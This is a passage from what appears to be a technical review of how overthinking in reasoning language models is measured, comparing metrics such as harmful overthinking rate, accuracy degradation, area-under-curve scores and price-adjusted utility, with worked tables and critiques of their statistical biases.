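The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions for which some prefix of the reasoning gives the correct answer but the final answer is wrong. In the invented chain, the first correct prefix has 500 tokens and the final answer is wrong, so the chain counts as harmful. It counts in full even though the model would also have been wrong with no thinking.

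The researchers tested five image-reasoning models on six benchmarks and made each one answer after every line of reasoning. The rates ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on questions about diagrams to 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of visual math problems. The researchers also tested two models on text alone.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Harmful rate | Accuracy at first correct prefix |
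|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding, so it adds no new evidence for stopping early. This is because stopping at the first correct prefix turns every harmful case into a correct answer and changes nothing else. The harmful rate also has no counterpart for errors that thinking repairs, even though full thinking beat no thinking by 19 to 33 points in these four tests.

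The AIME rates may come from very few problems. Qwen3's are all multiples of one twelfth, and InternS1's are all multiples of one eighteenth. This would happen if the researchers had used 12 and 18 problems, although AIME 2025 has 30.

To describe what happens between the first correct answer and the last, Caldarella and colleagues use a transition matrix, which counts how often each answer is followed by a right or wrong one at the next step. For the invented chain, it is:

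| | Next answer right | Next answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer right | 1 | 2 |
| Current answer wrong | 2 | 0 |

This matrix shows gains as well as losses, while the harmful rate shows only losses. In the researchers' matrix, a noticeable share of right answers turned wrong at the next step, and chains were more likely to stay wrong than to stay right. The researchers also followed chains after their first correct prefix. The probability of having the right answer dropped quickly and leveled off at around 20% after about 100 steps. But only very long chains last that many steps, so the changing mix of chains probably accounts for part of the drop.

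### Why the best stopping point exaggerates the loss

Accuracy Degradation can never be negative, because the end of the chain is included when choosing the best point. Measurement noise therefore pushes it up. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at every cut, so further reasoning has no effect on accuracy. With 20 cuts and 16 forced answers at each, the highest-scoring cut would average about 73%. The measured degradation would be about 23 points, although the true loss is zero.

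The average degradation fell as the researchers used more forced answers per cut, from 11.1 points with four to 9.9 with eight, 9.3 with twelve and 9.0 with all sixteen. It would probably keep falling with more. The average Overthinking Ratio also fell, from 75% to 64%. Splitting the forced answers in half, as with the questions when locating a curve's peak, would remove this bias.

A second bias would remain even with unlimited forced answers, because the best cut is chosen with hindsight. Suppose a model's chance of giving the right answer starts at 50%. Halfway through, that chance moves to either 75% or 25%, with equal probability. By the end, it is either 100% or 0%. It reaches 100% in three-quarters of the chains that were at 75% and in a quarter of those that were at 25%.

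| Chance of a right answer at start, middle and end | Share of chains | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 50%, 75%, 0% | 12.5% | 75 |
| 50%, 25%, 100% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 0% | 37.5% | 50 |

The average degradation is 28 points, yet stopping every chain at the start, in the middle or at the end gives the same 50% accuracy. No stopping rule that uses only what is known at the time could do better.

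*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* explains this in theory by splitting each change in the current answer's accuracy into an expected part, called drift, and a surprise that averages zero. Stopping early raises accuracy only if the drift still to come is negative. The best stopping point in hindsight reflects both drift and surprises. That study averaged out the surprises by running new continuations from a correct answer, and its estimate of the loss was only 3.6 points.

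The data from step-wise truncation probing also suggest that choosing the best token cap for each question with hindsight would raise average accuracy from 72% to about 76%. Choosing a separate stopping point for every chain, again with hindsight, would raise it to about 81%. More than half of the apparent gain therefore depends on treating chains for the same question differently, which is where luck has the most influence.

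### Early answers that were right by luck

The harmful overthinking rate counts a question if the final answer is wrong but at least one forced answer was correct, so it tends to rise with the number of points at which the reasoning is cut and an answer forced. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of ten cuts and again at the end would have a rate of about 71%.

Real forced answers often change for only a few steps, though they are not independent guesses. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. On questions with numerical answers, Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of 7.15 times per chain. The average dropped to 1.64 when they counted a new answer only after it had lasted several consecutive steps. The same rule would make the first correct prefix more meaningful.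 In the invented chain, requiring two consecutive correct answers would rule out the one at 500 tokens, so the model would first qualify at 2,000.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck does not explain their results. If it did, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. But it affected 11% of the multiple-choice questions that a model solved at some point and 24% of the open-ended ones. This is reasonable evidence against blind guessing, though the two groups contain different questions, and longer chains offer more chances to hit the right answer. A model that alternates between two answers can also give the right one by chance, whatever the format.

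Step-wise truncation probing gives similarly mixed results. Accuracy Degradation was largest, at 17 points, on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice. But it was still 12 points on LiveCodeBench, where a model is very unlikely to write a working program by luck.

The spacing of the cuts also affects the results. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* counted chains that had a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. Among 240 chains, it found five such chains when it cut every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven when it cut every 256. *ThinkBrake* (2025) forced an answer at every sentence boundary and reports that stopping at the right one would have corrected 61% of failures on AIME. That figure is probably higher because there were so many places to stop.

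Forcing an answer can also change it. Caldarella and colleagues force an answer by adding "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to the model's reasoning. Another wording ranked the questions in much the same order of difficulty, which suggests that the exact phrase matters little. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* compared forced answers with the answers the model gave from the same cut without the forcing text. Most cut chains produced no answer without that text, but when they did, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 86% of cases.

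One way to avoid the problem is to use only answers that the model writes down on its own. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) used a language model to find these answers in chains from eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. More than 90% of the checks a model made after its first written answer confirmed the answer it already had. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first written answer to the final one, although the reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

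### What the measures require

All of these measures need an answer key, so they can show that a better stopping point existed but can't help a model find it. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each chain once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tested 44 versions of practical stopping rules on its 1.5B model, and none both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

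*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) locates the earliest step at which a forced answer matches the model's own final answer, which requires no answer key. Across five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that step. This share measures how much reasoning left the answer unchanged, but it can't detect harm from further reasoning. If a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one, the wrong answer becomes the standard for comparison.

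Researchers also need the full text of the reasoning, and they must be able to cut it and make the model continue from the cut. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so outsiders cannot probe them this way. The three studies of lost answers at the start of this section used only models with downloadable weights. Probing also takes a lot of computation, since an average chain of about 8,300 tokens, cut every 256 tokens with 16 answers at each cut, requires more than 500 forced answers.

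Flip counts are the exception because they require only final answers. A researcher can compare a commercial model's answers at two effort levels, using repeated runs to account for random flips.

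## Scores that keep the curve or put a price on tokens

Flip counts and forced answers show how a model loses correct answers, but they don't show which model to choose or how many thinking tokens to allow. Other scores use accuracy itself rather than its rate of change, and treat tokens as a limit, a target or a cost. METR's review of capability metrics defines most of these scores and notes where some are undefined.

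### Picking one point on the curve

The simplest scores report a single point on the curve. The next table applies four of them to R1-32B on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rises from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000 and then falls to 53.1% at 16,000.

| Score | R1-32B on GPQA Diamond | When it has no value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a fixed budget | 54.8% at 8,000 tokens, 53.1% at 16,000 | Never |
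| Best accuracy over budgets | 55.6% | Never |
| Accuracy at the plateau | 55.6% or 53.1% | Accuracy is still rising at the largest budget |
| Tokens needed to reach 54% | About 7,300 | The model never reaches the target |

METR says evaluations typically report accuracy at a fixed budget, and considers this sufficient for most purposes if accuracy levels off early. Otherwise the choice of budget matters a lot. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Phi-4-reasoning scored 72% when it used about 6,070 tokens per question, but only 53% with a cap of 1,024. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 79% with about 380 tokens, so the cap could widen its lead from 7 points to as much as 25. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* found that how well six models performed under token caps depended more on how short their reasoning normally was than on their normal accuracy. Accuracy at a small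 fixed budget therefore partly measures brevity. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' advantage often appears only at large budgets, so a small budget can also understate how good those models are.

Muennighoff and colleagues' Performance metric is the best accuracy over all budgets, so it doesn't require choosing a budget in advance. But noise inflates it, as it does the accuracy at a chain's best stopping point. If seven budgets are equally accurate and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest measurement will average 1.4 points above the true accuracy.

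METR's definition of accuracy at the plateau assumes that the curve is concave, where each extra token adds less than the one before, and treats the plateau as roughly the same as accuracy at a high budget. The two differ when accuracy falls. R1-32B's accuracy stops rising at 55.6% and falls to 53.1% at the largest budget.

McFadyen and colleagues compare accuracy at the largest budget with accuracy at half that budget, and say that a curve has plateaued if accuracy grows by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, R1-32B has plateaued, even though its accuracy falls by 5.6 points per tenfold increase. This problem does not arise in their own study, where curves cannot fall. The rule is also sensitive to chance. They gave each model five attempts at each of 12 FrontierMath problems, so one extra success in the second half of the budget adds 5.5 points per tenfold increase,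 enough to turn a plateau into continued growth.

The number of tokens a model needs to first reach a target score does not change if accuracy later drops. R1-32B, for example, first reaches 54% at about 7,300 tokens and falls below it again at about 14,000. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* partly solves this with a "minimum sufficient budget", the smallest budget at which a model reaches 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays at or above that level at all larger budgets. For a 7B version of R1, this was 256 tokens on both GSM8K and MATH-500, although the 95% interval for MATH-500 covered every budget tested, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. On AIME, no budget met the definition.

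Another problem is that a target set relative to uncapped accuracy becomes easier to reach the more accuracy falls at the end of the curve. R1-32B's minimum sufficient budget on GPQA Diamond is 6,000 tokens when the reference is its accuracy at 16,000 tokens, but 8,000 when the reference is its peak accuracy.

### Area under the curve

Area scores use accuracy at every budget. Dividing the area under the curve by the range of budgets gives the average accuracy over that range, which is 52.5% for R1-32B between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. A user could expect this accuracy if every budget in the range were equally likely.

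A fall in accuracy lowers the area, but spreading the same fall over more tokens does not lower it further. Models A and B both dropped in a straight line from 80% to 70%, so each averages 75% over its own token range, even though B used far more tokens. A fair comparison needs the same token range for both models.

Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, define an area score called the Anytime Index, which rewards models for reaching good answers early. At each budget, they replace the measured quality with the best quality so far. If $m_j$ is this running best at budget $b_j$ and there are *n* budgets, the index is

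$$\frac{1}{q_{\text{top}}}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}w_j\,\frac{m_j+m_{j+1}}{2},\qquad w_j=\frac{b_{j+1}-b_j}{b_n-b_1},$$

where $q_{\text{top}}$ is the highest achievable quality and the weight $w_j$ is the share of the whole range that lies between two neighboring budgets. The running best never goes down, so no loss of accuracy can lower the index. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120B was 44.3% accurate at the largest budget and Grok-3 was 69.8% accurate. Yet gpt-oss-120B has the slightly higher index, 63.8 compared with 63.5. The index would suit a system that could recognize its best answer and keep it, but a user without an answer key cannot do that.

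### OptimalThinkingBench

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, use an area score that penalizes unnecessary tokens. It doesn't need a scaling curve, because the horizontal axis is a threshold applied to answers the model has already given. At each threshold, they count the correct answers that used fewer thinking tokens than the threshold, and they average the result over thresholds from 0 to 1,000. For one question with correctness *a* (1 or 0) and *n* thinking tokens, this simplifies to

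$$\frac{1}{1000}\int_0^{1000}a\,\mathbf{1}[n<t]\,dt=a\,\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{n}{1000}\right).$$

A correct answer scores 1 with no thinking, 0.6 with 400 tokens, and 0 with 1,000 or more. A wrong answer always scores 0.

The researchers apply this score to 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter rod is. On 610 difficult puzzles and competition problems, they measure ordinary accuracy without penalizing tokens. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is closer to the lower one. The next table shows some of the results for the 33 models they tested.

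| Model | Accuracy, easy | Thinking tokens, easy | Area score, easy | Accuracy, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6% | 65.0% | 71.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3% | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4% | 32.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
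| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6% | 55.5% | 23.2% |

o3 had the best overall score. Models without thinking did well on the easy questions but poorly on the hard ones, while most thinking models wrote hundreds of tokens on easy questions for little or no gain in accuracy.

The ranking depends heavily on the limit of 1,000 tokens. Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on both sets of questions, almost tripling it on the hard ones, yet its overall score fell. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, its area score with thinking would be at least 82% and its overall score about 66%, twice its overall score without thinking.

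### Subtracting a price

The area score in OptimalThinkingBench charges correct answers for their tokens. A more direct approach is to charge for all tokens and subtract the cost from accuracy. If a thousand tokens cost λ percentage points, the utility of a budget *b* with accuracy *A* and token use *T* (in thousands) is

$$U(b)=A(b)-\lambda\,T(b).$$

For a given accuracy, every extra thousand tokens lowers utility by λ, whether accuracy rose or fell as the model used more tokens. Utility therefore avoids the ranking reversal that affects slopes. With λ set to 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens, model A scores 70 − 3 = 67 and model B scores 70 − 11 = 59, so the more wasteful model ranks lower. Utility also ranks models C and D correctly, at 34 and 76.5.

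A price also identifies the best budget. The next table shows R1-32B's utility on GPQA Diamond, assuming that it uses its whole budget.

| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Utility at 0.5 points per 1,000 | Utility at 2 points per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 37.4 |
| 4,000 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 40.2 |
| 6,000 | 52.5 | 49.5 | **40.5** |
| 8,000 | 54.8 | **50.8** | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | **55.6** | 50.6 | 35.6 |
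| 12,000 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 30.9 |
| 16,000 | 53.1 | 45.1 | 21.1 |

The best budget is 10,000 tokens if tokens are free, 8,000 at the lower price and 6,000 at the higher one. At the lower price, the scores for 8,000 and 10,000 tokens differ by only 0.2 points, less than half a question, which is too little to tell reliably which budget is better.

Slopes between neighboring budgets help a user decide whether to raise the budget. From 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, accuracy rises by 0.4 points per 1,000 tokens, which is below the price of 0.5, so the increase is not worthwhile. On a concave curve, a user can keep raising the budget until the next slope drops below the price. If the curve dips and then recovers, this rule can stop too early, so comparing utility at every budget is safer.

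Zhou and colleagues also subtract a price, but they set it relative to the largest budget tested:

$$U_\lambda(t)=A(t)-\lambda\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}.$$

With accuracy as a fraction, λ = 0.5 and a maximum of 16,000 tokens, the penalty is 3.1 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. Extending the tests to 32,000 tokens would halve the penalty, even if the model and the user's needs stayed the same. With the 3.1-point penalty, the paper recommends stopping at about 6,000 tokens, but its own AIME accuracies give R1-32B a higher utility at 4,000 tokens (34.0) than at 6,000 (31.5).

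Dividing is another way to penalize token use. It does not cause a reversal if the score divides accuracy, which is never negative, rather than the change in accuracy. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) divides average accuracy by the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations per question. This barely penalizes waste, since for a model that uses 10<sup>15</sup> operations, tripling the computation without changing accuracy lowers the score by only 3%.

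METR's review mentions a ratio called cost-of-pass, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Measured in tokens, it is 8,600 per correct answer for model A at its larger budget and 31,400 for B. But it can rank a very inaccurate model above an accurate one. A model that is right 10% of the time with 100 tokens needs 1,000 tokens per correct answer, while one that is right 90% of the time with 2,000 tokens needs about 2,200. Preferring the first makes sense only if a user can check answers and retry cheaply.

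### Who chooses the price

Researchers cannot measure the right price, because it depends on what a correct answer is worth to the user. If a thousand tokens cost *c* dollars and a correct answer is worth *v* dollars, the price in percentage points is

$$\lambda=100\,\frac{c}{v}.$$

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million thinking tokens, or one cent per thousand. A penalty of 0.5 points per thousand tokens then means that a correct answer is worth $2. OptimalThinkingBench takes 100 points off a correct answer for its first 1,000 tokens, which would make the answer worth one cent. That value may be reasonable for converting meters to centimeters, but not for a medical question.

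Sun and colleagues add the user's waiting time to the provider's charge, valuing it at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. When they tested GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. At 100 tokens per second, waiting would add about nine cents per thousand tokens to the example above. If a correct answer is still worth $2, the price rises from 0.5 to about 5.2 points per thousand tokens, and the best budget for R1-32B in the table drops to 2,000 tokens. Charging the full wage for the whole wait overstates the cost for someone who does other work while the model runs.

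Thinking tokens can also be a poor guide to what an agent costs to run. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort. With reasoning off, the agent called the model 21.5 times per task instead of 5.4, and each call processed the task's growing history again. A score that priced only thinking tokens would have rated the more expensive setting better.

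A fixed price per point also doesn't suit every user, because it values all gains of the same size equally. METR notes that a 5-point gain can be worth much more when it makes a model fully reliable than when the model still fails more than half the time, so some users would need a nonlinear utility function.

### Who sets the budget

METR defines an agent's expenditure-adjusted score as its utility at its best budget. With a price of 0.5 points, models A and B both score 79, because both do best at 2,000 tokens, where they are 80% accurate. The harm at larger budgets doesn't affect the score. This is the main limitation of every score taken at the best budget, including the best accuracy over budgets.

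This is reasonable for a user who can set the budget, because they can run either model with 2,000 tokens and avoid the decline. But many people use the default setting, and some models control their own reasoning length. If A and B normally run at their larger budgets, their users get utilities of 67 and 59 instead of 79. Similarly, R1-32B's best utility on GPQA Diamond is 50.8, but a user whose software always allows 16,000 tokens gets 45.1, which is 5.7 points lower.

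Even users who can change the reasoning effort may not know which level to choose. Sun and colleagues compare it to services such as car repair, where customers cannot tell how much work they needed even after seeing the result. They also let models choose their own effort level from the task description, but this was not consistently better than choosing at random. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a separate program that decided whether Qwen3 models should answer each question with or without thinking. It raised the overall score from 24.3% to 46.9%, but always using the right mode for each half of the benchmark would have given 61.2%.

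*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* calculates the highest accuracy possible at each average number of tokens for three kinds of control: switching thinking on or off for each question, setting a cap for each question, and stopping each chain separately. Finer control always did at least as well as coarser control. These maximum accuracies assume perfect choices, and the three published methods the researchers tested all fell short of them.

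Users can get closer to the best result when they have a reliable way to check answers. Sun and colleagues started at the lowest effort level and moved to the highest only after a failed check. Compared with always using the highest level, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Tasks solved at low effort were not rerun, so higher effort could not turn those correct answers into wrong ones.

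### What researchers should report

In their August 2026 paper on evaluating test-time scaling, Hariri and colleagues ask authors to plot the complete system's performance against all the tokens it uses. The total includes tokens from discarded attempts, such as those in rejection sampling, and from any calls to a model that checks or selects answers. They also ask authors to report waiting time and memory use separately, because these can't be added to a token count.

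Hariri and colleagues also ask authors to describe the prompt, the sampling method, the stopping rule and how the system chooses its final answer. The stopping rule matters even with a high token limit. In the paper's tests on competition math, 16% of gpt-oss-20B's high-effort responses reached the cap of 81,920 tokens, compared with none at low effort. The researchers also warn that resampling the questions from a single set of answers does not show how much results would vary between runs.

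McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend reporting accuracy as a function of computation and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. METR also recommends telling a model its budget and how it will be scored, since a model told it must stop soon may work differently. For the same reason, cutting one long run at several points may not give the same curve as separate runs with different budgets.

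### The measures compared

In the next table, a steady fall means accuracy drops from the smallest budget onward, and a hump means it rises and then falls. Wasted tokens are extra tokens that do not improve accuracy.

| Measure | Input needed | Steady fall | Hump | Wasted tokens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise slope | Accuracy and tokens at several budgets | Negative | Can be positive | Make a loss look smaller | Two close budgets can outweigh the rest |
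| Least-squares slope | Same | Negative | Can be positive | Make a loss look smaller | Depends on the range of budgets |
| Median pairwise slope | Same | Negative | Can be positive | Make a loss look smaller | Combines the rise and the fall |
| Slope per doubling, elasticity | Same | Negative | Can be positive | Make a loss look smaller | Stretch the rise at small budgets |
| Slopes before and after the peak | Same | Negative | One positive, one negative | Make the fall look smaller | Noise exaggerates the fall after the peak |
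| ARISE | Answers and tokens for each question | Negative | Often negative | Shrink gains and enlarge losses | Random flips lower the score |
| Flip counts and flip ratio | Answers to each question | More negative flips than positive | Depends on the interval | No effect | Random flips count as changes |
| Overthinking Ratio | Forced answers along each chain | High | Depends on where the peak is | Raise it | Can be high without any harm |
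| Accuracy Degradation | Same | Positive | Positive | No effect | Hindsight exaggerates the loss |
| Harmful overthinking rate | Same | Counts lost answers | Counts lost answers | No effect | Leaves out errors that thinking corrects |
| Accuracy at a fixed budget | Accuracy at one budget | Lower at a larger budget | Depends on the budget | No effect within the limit | The choice of budget can decide the ranking |
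| Best accuracy over budgets | Accuracy at several budgets | Accuracy at the smallest budget | Peak accuracy | No effect | Leaves out harm beyond the best budget |
| Accuracy at the plateau | Same | Can mistake the fall for a plateau | Peak or final accuracy | No effect | Assumes that accuracy levels off |
| Tokens for a target score | Accuracy and tokens at several budgets | Smallest budget or no value | Tokens at the first crossing | Raise it if they come before the target | A later fall does not count |
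| Area under the curve | Same | Below starting accuracy | Averages the rise and the fall | No effect if they only stretch the curve | Depends on the range of budgets |
| Anytime Index | Same | Stays at the starting level | Stays at the peak level | Lower it if they delay a gain | No fall can lower it |
| OptimalThinkingBench area score | Answers and tokens at one setting | Lower at a larger budget | Depends on the setting | Lower it, up to 1,000 tokens | Sets a very high price on tokens |
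| Accuracy per unit of log compute | Accuracy and compute at one setting | Lower at a larger budget | Depends on the setting | Lower it slightly | Barely penalizes waste |
| Cost-of-pass | Cost and accuracy at one setting | Worse at a larger budget | Depends on the setting | Raise the cost | Can favor cheap, inaccurate models |
| Utility at the budget in use | Accuracy, tokens and a price | Lower at a larger budget | Falls beyond the best budget | Always lower it | Someone must choose the price |
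| Utility at the best budget | Same, at several budgets | Utility at the smallest budget | Utility at or before the peak | No effect beyond the best budget | Misleads when the user does not set the budget |
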